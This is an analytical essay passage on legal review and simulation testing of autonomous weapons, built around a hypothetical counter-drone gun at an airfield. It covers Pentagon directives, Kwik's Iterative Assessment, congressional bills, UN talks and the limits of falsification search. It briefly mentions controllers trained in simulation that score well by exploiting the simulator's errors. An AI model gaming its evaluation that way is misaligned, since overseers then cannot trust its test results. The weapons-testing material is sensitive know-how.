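On June 5, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) required Defense Secretary Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year afterwards. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) objected to a rapid rewrite and asked Hegseth in a letter how the department would limit the risks if the new version sped up fielding, compressed testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement.

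The deadline passed on September 3. Nearly three weeks later, Wood and Hamilton still described the directive's senior review as current policy. Reports from October and November on the Pentagon's plans for autonomous weapons and counter-drone defences do not mention a new version. The 2023 text is therefore probably still in force in December 2026, although the department could have revised it without publicity.

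Officials also describe the directive as stricter than it is. In *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a department official told NOTUS that a human operator "has always been in the loop". Horowitz pointed out that the United States has no requirement for a human in the loop. The directive instead calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that the Arms Control Association notes has lacked a clear definition.

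### Faster approval for counter-drone weapons

A memorandum that Hegseth signed on September 28, 2026, applies more directly to weapons like the airfield gun. It is meant to get counter-drone weapons into use sooner. According to the department's summary, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, the armed services will not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Lawyers should generally finish their reviews within ten days of receiving the information they need.

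ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that officials must use test results and approvals from other parts of the government when commanders face the same threat. They must also grant interim approvals when testing indicates a low or manageable risk. This avoids repeating tests, but a result from one base can mislead officials at another, because the two may face the same drone but have very different numbers of light aircraft nearby.

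Anyone who refuses a request to use a counter-drone weapon has to sign an explanation. A corrected version of Hegseth's counter-drone memo, dated November 5, directs officials to record delays and refusals as a "risk of inaction", as Vincent reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (2026). It also drops a line about coordinating a fielding review with a particular Pentagon lawyer. Delay is a real risk, since a drone that gets through can kill people. But a tester who wants to hold back a gun after finding one bad shot in simulation now has to justify the delay in writing, and the published accounts describe no similar requirement for an approval that turns out to be wrong.

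The British test, the American directive and the counter-drone memo treat three events at the airfield differently:

| Event | British legal review | Senior review under 3000.09, if the gun needs one | Counter-drone safety review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers raise the threshold to 0.99 | Yes, because its capability changes | Only if the change is substantial | Only if it creates a new risk |
| The same gun moves to busier airspace | Yes, if this changes its use | Yes, if the environment is substantially different | Depends on what counts as the same use |
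| A search finds an old fault | No clear trigger | No clear trigger | No clear trigger |

Repairing the old fault can trigger a review because the repair is a change, but a commander's decision to leave the fault in place does not, which is the wrong way round.

A person must be responsible for the repair, even if a language model writes it. A Pentagon software instruction that took effect on September 8 requires a person to review and approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function. Developers remain accountable for the code and must record the models and significant datasets they used to generate or test it, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*.

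### Iterative Assessment

Kwik's proposal is meant to close the gap in the last row of the table. He imagines drones that kill several civilians during a month-long operation because a traditional clothing pattern, seen from one angle, confuses the software. The makers had tested the drones on typical local clothing and missed this case. Several platoons report similar incidents. People now know more about the weapon, but the software and the surroundings have not changed since it was approved, so most rules on repeating a review would not apply.

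His answer, which he calls Iterative Assessment, has two parts. In the first, lawyers treat every approval as provisional. They keep collecting data after the weapon enters service, without waiting for complaints, and revise the approval when they learn something important. For the drones, they might ban use in regions where people wear those patterns. In a second example, a chatbot that helps select targets becomes less accurate when officers write urgently. Kwik thinks the lawyers could reasonably withdraw its approval altogether, because other moods might affect it too.

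The second part is for the units using the weapon, since a formal review would probably take longer than the month in which the civilians died. After each use, commanders check for harm to civilians through surveillance and respond to what they find. NATO's targeting procedures already end with an assessment of each attack, so this would extend an existing practice.

Kwik argues that the spirit of the law of armed conflict creates a duty to take all feasible steps to prevent a failure from recurring once the risk becomes knowable. He doesn't claim that the full framework is binding. Article 36 refers to the study, development, acquisition and adoption of a weapon, and he accepts that it is hard to derive from it a duty to keep reviewing the weapon after adoption. Continuous monitoring would also be a heavy burden for poorer states.

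Some lawyers may object to approving a weapon provisionally, since Article 36 requires states to determine whether its use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Kwik replies that many already interpret the article as covering only normal expected use, judged at the time of the review. That reply is fair if nobody could have found the fault, but much weaker if the reviewers skipped a search that would have found it in an afternoon.

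### A failure found only in simulation

Kwik's examples begin with deaths, and he writes about the duty to prevent their recurrence. His reason for that duty applies just as well to failures found in simulation, even though nobody has died and there is strictly nothing to repeat. An earlier work of his, which he cites, defines a genuine accident partly by whether anyone could have foreseen the outcome. After a simulated gun has shot down a simulated light aircraft, the people who saw the result can foresee a real gun doing the same.

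How much the testers know depends on the failure. Anyone who accepts that crowds move and maps age can check on paper that an outdated population map causes wrongful shots, so that failure is established as soon as the search reports it. The shot in low sun depends on how the simulator renders glare. The testers know that the gun fires if the classifier reports 0.96, but they do not yet know whether the classifier would report 0.96 with the real camera.

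This kind of uncertainty is a reason to test the camera quickly, and it can also justify a temporary restriction. Suppose testers estimate a 20% chance that the real camera has the same fault. A light aircraft with two people aboard flies in the dangerous conditions about once a month, so about half a flight is expected during the two-week camera test. Leaving automatic fire on until the test is done adds 0.2 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.2 expected deaths, twice the rule's limit for one interception. The commander can avoid most of that risk by requiring an operator's decision when the sun is low, though this will slow some responses to real drones.

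The airfield commander should be told first, because the commander can impose that restriction the same day. The manufacturer needs the scenario and random seeds to reproduce the failure, and the lawyers and officials who approved the gun need to know that they relied on incomplete evidence. Other units with the same software should also be told at once. In Kwik's example, several platoons encountered the same fault separately, and aboard the Gettysburg the watch team did not know that its identification system was malfunctioning. The counter-drone memo already requires officials to use each other's approvals and test results, and the same channels could carry warnings to every base that relied on an approval.

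Kwik's choice of "knowable" rather than "known" matters because, if the duty began only when somebody knew about a failure, a manufacturer could avoid it by never running a search. A duty based on what feasible testing would have revealed applies whether or not the manufacturer searched. It also grows more demanding as searches become easier to run, because a fault that was practically impossible to find in 2012 may now take one night to find on a computer cluster.

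### Publishing test failures

The Pentagon tells the public very little about its reviews of autonomous weapons. In 2023 a spokesperson said the department could not comment on how the Directive 3000.09 review applied to any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). In June 2026 the outlet still described the department as largely unforthcoming in *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*.

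One argument for secrecy is that an enemy could use a published counterexample as instructions. Another is that publicity would reduce the number of faults that anyone finds and repairs. A team that searches hard and reports 400 wrongful shots will look worse than one that barely searches and reports none. If every failure becomes a headline or evidence in a lawsuit, a programme manager therefore has a reason to order easy scenarios and stop testing early.

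This is a serious objection to publishing failure counts alone, but secrecy has a similar effect. A manager who can hide a bad result has little reason to fix the problem, and outsiders cannot tell a careful programme from a careless one. The department could protect honest testers by sending full results in confidence to everyone who uses or approves the weapon. The public version could omit the exact thresholds and scenarios but report how much effort went into the search, what kinds of failure it found and whether engineers had repaired them. Readers could then see that the team with 400 failures had searched much harder.

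Public research suggests that testing can remain candid when its results are published. Lee's team published the near collisions it found in ACAS X and also reported them to the developers, and the REBAR paper reported that its drone often marked targets near bystanders. Neither system was a fielded weapon whose faults an enemy could immediately exploit, so these cases support publishing the kinds of failure more than publishing the details.

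### Continuous reviews or a legal minimum

Wood and Hamilton want reviews to run throughout development, because a model benefits from retraining on recent battlefield data and testing can take longer than building the next version. A review that starts only when a weapon is ready will always lag behind, and any defect it finds may force engineers to redo several versions. They propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defence companies. They don't want to weaken the reviews, and they note that many rules that look unnecessary exist because of past accidents, some of them fatal.

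An on-site adviser could notice that a rule lacks a condition, such as a check for bystanders, before engineers spent a year building on that rule. But the companies would decide when to ask for advice, and the proposal is meant to add no oversight. Because the adviser may never hear about an embarrassing failure, the scheme would be a useful addition to an independent review but a poor substitute for one.

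Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wants Congress to set limits that the Pentagon cannot change by memo. It proposes a five-second minimum for a human decision, which commanders could waive, and a requirement that suppliers document a system's known failure modes, training data and suitable uses before they win a contract. It argues that adding human control becomes much harder once forces have bought a weapon and built their plans around it. It also points out that autonomy is most useful when communications fail or decisions must be very fast, which is when people are least able to catch a mistake.

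The disclosure proposal would help with engagement rules more than the time limit would, because the airfield gun would probably be exempt from the limit. But the value of a list of known failures depends on the search that produced it, so buyers would also need to see how the supplier searched.

### The Senate committee's bill

On June 10, 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill, which would write the directive's review process into law. The Arms Control Association reports that the draft would require that operators be able to supervise autonomous weapons, intervene and take manual control, and that the weapons record the data and logic they used to select targets. The committee largely supported autonomous weapons and urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

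The draft would also create a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Including simulated failures would solve much of the problem of who must be told, but it is unclear from the published description whether officials would include them. Simulations can produce thousands of near misses, so somebody would have to group them by cause first.

A House committee's version would extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. In October, Congress had not agreed on a final bill. Another part of the Senate draft would set up a robotics command with its own operational test authority, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. This raises the question of how independent the command's tests would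 be.

The Senate draft makes the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for checking that the weapons work against adaptive enemies. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office cut to 46 people, about half its previous staff, and the Arms Control Association reports that the department's latest budget request would reduce the office's funding by two-thirds. Current staffing may differ from the number in the order, but an office of that size would struggle to examine every revised threshold itself.

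### The meeting in Geneva

Human Rights Watch wants a treaty because it believes nobody can program a weapon in advance for every situation. On that view, revising a threshold after each failure doesn't prepare the weapon for the next unforeseen case, and no review can fix this. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a binding ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people, with limits on the rest. The airfield gun would probably be legal under those limits, unless states decided that a classifier with surprising failures made the gun unpredictable.

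In November 2026, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate binding rules. About 100 countries supported such rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The meeting ended on November 21 with a compromise. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that a group of government experts has two years to develop an instrument and will recommend whether it should be binding.

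The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement to extend talks a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate", according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. The agreement creates no new duty to review a weapon after a failure. The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 members could block a binding text in 2028.

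## What a search that finds no failure can show

Suppose testers run 200,000 directed-search scenarios against the revised airfield rule and the gun never fires wrongly. The programme manager concludes that the team searched hard and found no failure, so the rule is safe to use. That argument has five premises:

1. The simulator behaves like the world.
2. The scenario space contains the dangerous conditions.
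3. The search would have found a failure if one existed.
4. The failure criterion recognises a wrongful shot.
5. The system, its surroundings and the enemy stay as they were during the test.

If the five premises are independent and each has a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If any premise is false, the rule may still be safe, but the search's failure to find a problem is a poor reason to believe that it is.

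### The simulator and the real sensor

A simulator that is easier than the real world hides failures, and more searching in it will not expose them. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) measured this in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, using a model car on indoor tracks and a simulated copy of it. They tested two driving programs. One found obstacles with a laser sensor and planned a path around them, and the other was a neural network that steered directly from camera images. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left its lane.

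| Program and course | Failures in reality | Failures in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Laser-based, harder course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Laser-based, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Camera-based, harder course | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Camera-based, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

On the harder course, the laser-based program completed every run in simulation but failed four of its eight real runs. When the team gave it the true positions of the obstacles, it completed all eight runs in both settings, so its failures came from errors in perception. The samples are small, and if simulation and reality had the same failure rate, all four failures would still fall among the real runs about 4% of the time. For the camera-based network, simulation overstated or understated performance depending on the room.

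Testers can answer that a simulator doesn't have to be accurate in every respect. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of how several companies test self-driving cars, notes that a simulator can be adequate for testing a car's planning but unsuitable for testing its perception. At the airfield, a crude simulator can expose the failure caused by an old population map, but a search that finds no failure in low sun is informative only if the simulator models glare accurately.

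Testers can also combine the real sensor with simulated objects. In the model-car experiment, the team drew simulated obstacles into live data from the car's sensors, and the failure counts then matched the real ones in all four rows of the table. The airfield's camera could film the evening sky while software draws a light aircraft into the picture, although a drawn aircraft might not reflect light as a real one does.

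Few studies trace an error from the sensor to the test result. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 235 studies of self-driving cars. Of these, 179 tried to reduce the gap between simulation and reality, but only three reported measurements in all four of the review's categories: perception, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. The review also warns against relying on repeated simulations, which reduce the effect of chance but leave modelling errors in place, or on agreement between two simulators, since both can be wrong.

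In RAPT's underwater trials, the real boundaries lay some way from the simulated ones. This result and the evidence from cars are enough to reject the first premise as a general assumption. Engineers have to support it separately for each sensor and each kind of failure.

### Conditions that nobody put in the test

In *Known Unknowns*, a report for the UN's disarmament research institute, Holland Michel (2021) argues that autonomous systems need data that is complete, relevant, accurate and similar to the data they were built and tested on. War is too harsh and changeable to supply such data reliably, and enemies falsify it. Some failures will therefore be inevitable, but no one can anticipate what they will be.

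Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* gives the example of an infrared sensor that picks up heat from several radiators standing together, which the software classifies as people. Engineers are unlikely to list radiators as a parameter, so no search would try them. The article also describes a 2020 video presentation in which an executive boasted that a targeting algorithm could distinguish military from civilian vehicles. In the same video, the algorithm marked a tree and a person walking in a parking lot as identical targets.

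In UNIDIR's 2021 announcement of the report, Holland Michel calls the failure modes of autonomous systems "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". That description fits the radiator case but is too strong for the tree case, where anyone could have found the error by pointing the camera at a parking lot. Even a longer list of parameters will always leave something out.

A better defence is to search over the effects of bad data instead of its causes. At the airfield, radiators, balloons and glare can all give a harmless track a high score. Testers can have the search set the classifier's score directly, for example to 0.97 for two seconds, and see whether anything else in the system prevents the shot. If nothing does, they know that a classifier error alone could cause the gun to fire on a light aircraft, and they didn't have to imagine what might cause the error. They still don't know how often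 such an error would happen, and the search can only inject kinds of error that someone has thought of.

Engineers can check part of the second premise against records. Suppose the radar logs 50,000 tracks in a month, and 400 of them have a speed or height outside the tested ranges. The scenario space then left out at least 0.8% of ordinary traffic. Logs from a month without attacks can't show whether the scenario space covers the attacks the gun is meant to stop.

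### Failures that the search misses

Researchers can test the third premise directly by running search tools on systems they know can fail. *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI* (2021) compared four falsification methods on computer-controlled machinery, some of it run by neural networks. Every method failed to break at least one system that another method broke. Simulated annealing, for instance, never broke either of two versions of an engine's fuel controller, so a team that used only that method would have reported no failures in them.

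*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* describes ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition in which developers of these tools have compared them on shared problems since 2017. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) uses the competition's problems to test a search in which a language model proposes each scenario. The model receives the names of the inputs and outputs, the earlier results, and when each run came closest to failing. The search needed fewer simulations on average than the existing tools on 14 of 21 requirements.

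On six of the requirements, the language model usually found a failure in its first simulation, before it had any scores to learn from. The input names probably explain much of this. If a car must stay below a certain speed and one of the inputs is called "throttle", full throttle is an obvious first guess. The problems are also public, so they may have been in the model's training data. The approach could plausibly help find a failure caused by low sun at the airfield, where the wording suggests what to test, but there is less reason to expect it to find a rounding error.

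A search method that finds easy faults may still miss hard ones. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) searched for failures using a neural network that imitates the system under test. One method of searching that network was the fastest on most problems but failed on the hardest, where a different method succeeded. Overall, the neural-network approach found failures in only 14 of 37 problems, partly because it could handle just one type of requirement. Benchmarks built from known failures are also likely to overstate every tool's performance, because they leave out failures that no tool has found.

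None of this is a reason to return to random testing. *Automated Unit Test Case Generation* (2025), a review of research on ordinary software, concludes that directed search outperforms random testing. In one comparison it cites, a larger budget improved a directed tool's results by 5.6% and a random tool's by 1.2%.

How much a clean search should reassure anyone depends on how often the search finds a fault that is there. Let f be the probability, before the search, that the rule has a serious fault within the scenario space, and let d be the probability that the search would find it. After a search that finds nothing, the probability of a fault is

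f × (1 − d) ÷ [f × (1 − d) + (1 − f)].

With f at 50%, the results are:

| Chance that the search finds an existing fault | Chance of a fault after a clean search |
|---|---|
| 30% | 41% |
| 60% | 29% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 99% | 1% |

If a weak search finds no failure, the chance that a fault remains barely falls, however many computers the search used. Engineers can estimate d, the probability that the search finds a fault if one exists, by planting faults in copies of the software and counting how many it finds. If it finds 18 of 20, the estimate is 90%, but with so few planted faults the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. If the chance of a fault was 50% before the search, a search that found nothing would lower it to between about 1% and 24%. Planted faults may also be easier to find than real ones, because engineers plant only faults they can imagine.

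A second search method helps most when it misses different faults from the first. If each method misses one fault in ten and the misses are independent, one fault in a hundred escapes both. Two methods guided by the same failure score are not independent, because a region where the score is flat gives neither of them a direction to search.

### Wrongful shots that pass the test

A search can run a scenario in which the engagement rules fail and still record a pass. *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026), which is about tests that language models write for ordinary software, distinguishes triggering a fault from detecting it. A test triggers a fault when it makes the program misbehave, but it detects the fault only if it also contains the correct result to compare with the program's output.

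Tests often take their expected results from the program being tested. *PROGRESS* (2026) explains that tools which generate regression tests can record faulty behaviour as the expected result. The airfield's engineers would make this mistake if they ran the approved version of the gun on 10,000 scenarios and used its decisions as the expected results. Every wrongful shot would then count as correct, and a repaired version that held fire would fail the test. *PROGRESS* derives its requirements from what the developers intended the program to do, which avoids this problem as long as someone has stated the intention correctly.

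*Physical AI* (2026) describes a simulated robot that gets credit for inserting a part to the right depth, although the part would not stay in a real fixture. A simulated gun could similarly get credit for every track it destroys, even if one is a light aircraft.

People can check the criterion by reviewing runs that passed. Suppose officers and lawyers review 200 randomly chosen runs in which the gun fired and the computer recorded no failure. If 2% of such shots were wrongful, the sample would have a 98% chance of including at least one wrongful shot. If only 0.1% were wrongful, the chance would drop to 18%, so a review of this size will probably find common mistakes but miss rare ones. The reviewers also need to look at runs in which the gun did not fire, or they would miss the festival case.

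Reviewers may disagree about a shot because they disagree about what counts as proportionate harm, which is still disputed. The search cannot settle that dispute, but testers can record which view the criterion follows, so that a commander who holds another view knows that the search's finding no failures doesn't cover that view.

### Changes after the test

A test covers one version of the software in one set of conditions. In Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, the researcher Ayeza Areej argues that certification means less for a weapon that keeps learning in service, especially since an enemy can use camouflage, deception and jamming to distort what it learns. The concern is mostly about future systems for now, since Areej acknowledges that the recent drone strikes in Ukraine discussed in the article did not involve weapons learning from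 the battlefield.

The simplest answer is to freeze the software. Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) suggest a compromise in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, a paper from the Institute for Defense Analyses, which advises the Pentagon. A weapon could keep learning in service but act on what it has learned only after people have examined it. Each update would then be a new version, and engineers could repeat the search before the weapon used it.

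Engineers don't have to repeat every test and proof after each change. In their review, Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend working out which earlier evidence a change affects. A new camera lens at the airfield would undermine the tests with low sun but not the proof that the gun holds fire when reported harm exceeds 0.1. Engineers can misjudge what a change affects, and the researchers call for experiments that count how many changed results a partial retest would miss.

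A search by the defenders that finds no failure is weaker evidence a year into a war than on the first day, even if the gun hasn't been modified, because the enemy can adapt. An enemy who captures a gun can search its software too, with no deadline, and needs to find only one repeatable failure.

### One fault across a whole force

Sparrow and colleagues add that machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in the same way, possibly at the same time across a whole force.

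Suppose drones attack 100 bases in one region on the same day, and each base's defence has a 1% chance of failing. If the defences are run by human crews who err independently, one base will be hit on average, and the chance that ten or more are hit is less than one in a million. If all the bases instead use the same gun, and it fails only in a kind of weather that covers the whole region on 1% of days, the average is still one base, but there is a 1% chance that all 100 are hit.

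An enemy who recognises the weather in which the rules fail can wait for it, and the average failure rate is then no longer useful. Less automatic systems have also shared faults. The Gettysburg's identification problem, for example, was present across the fleet.

Human crews are not fully independent either. The Army trained its Patriot crews alike, so many of them might have made the same mistake. Once somebody has noticed a fault that every gun shares, it is also faster to fix, because engineers can send one correction to all the guns, while retraining 100 crews takes months.

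Fitting half the guns with another manufacturer's classifier would limit the damage from a fault, but the second system would also need testing. The two classifiers might still fail together if both manufacturers trained on the same pictures. A commander who accepts a 9% chance of a remaining fault in one gun should want a much lower figure before fitting the same software at 100 bases, because every gun would share the fault.

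### One failure against many passes

A single valid counterexample refutes the claim that the gun never fires wrongly within the scenario space. Passed runs can prove the claim only if testers run every scenario, which is impossible when the sun's angle and an aircraft's height vary continuously.

A counterexample proves a fault only if it is valid. The camera-based model car failed on the harder course only in simulation, so a search there would have returned convincing failures of a program that worked on the real car. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) notes that control programs trained in simulation can score well by exploiting the simulator's errors, and a search for failures can exploit them too. Before accepting a counterexample, testers should check that the scenario is physically possible, that it stays within the stated ranges, and that the real sensor produces the input that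 caused the shot.

A valid counterexample also refutes only the claim it contradicts. One wrongful shot disproves the claim that the gun never fires wrongly, but it is compatible with the claim that the gun does so less than once in a million encounters. Testers can use passed runs to support a claim about rates through the 3 ÷ n limit, if they draw scenarios in the proportions the gun will meet. Sparrow and colleagues think those proportions are likely to be unknown for autonomous systems, even without an enemy.

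Real-world testing has the same problem. *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (Zhong, Tang and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate that it would take more than 11 billion miles of road driving to show, with 95% confidence, that self-driving cars were 20% safer than an average human driver.

### What a commander has without the search

All five objections also apply to the alternatives. A few dozen live trials use the real camera but cover far fewer conditions. Experts can overlook the same festival crowd that a scenario space omits. A commander who rejects automated search still has to decide whether to switch the gun on, and has less evidence about when it fails.

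Failures that the search finds are useful even when engineers cannot fix them. Popular Science points out that soldiers who know that a targeting camera may confuse trees with civilians can watch for that error in battle. They have no reason to suspect an error that never appeared in testing.

Sparrow and colleagues write that efficient searches for problem areas will be one key to testing complex autonomous systems but "may not be sufficient". They recommend combining all the available evidence into one argument. The military already does this with explosives. They enter service after analyses estimate the chance of a catastrophe at less than one in a million or one in ten million, which is too low for any affordable series of tests to show.

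For the airfield, the manager could replace "the rule is safe to use" with a statement like this one:

- The result applies to version 12 of the software, with the present camera and radar.
- The search covered up to 400 people near the airfield, crowds moving at no more than 50 metres a minute, one or two light aircraft, and no jamming.
- In 200,000 runs it found no shot with a true expected harm above 0.1.
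- The same search found 18 of 20 planted faults.
- Engineers repeated 300 of the passed scenarios with the real camera, and the gun's decision never changed to a wrongful shot.

Another person can check each line. A tester can rerun the search or plant different faults, and a commander can compare the ranges with the day's conditions. A cycle race exceeds the range for speed, and a festival with 600 people exceeds the range for crowd size. By the 3 ÷ n rule, the result in the last line means that about one passed scenario in 100 could still end in a wrongful shot with the real camera, so a commander may reasonably ask for more runs.

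People may shorten the statement of what was tested as they pass it on, until the officer on duty hears only that the gun passed. Engineers can guard against this by adding the tested ranges to the program that monitors the gun, so that it also blocks automatic fire when the crowd is larger than those tested or a third aircraft appears. This works only for limits the system can measure, and nothing at the airfield would detect an unfamiliar object that the classifier has mistaken for a drone with high confidence.
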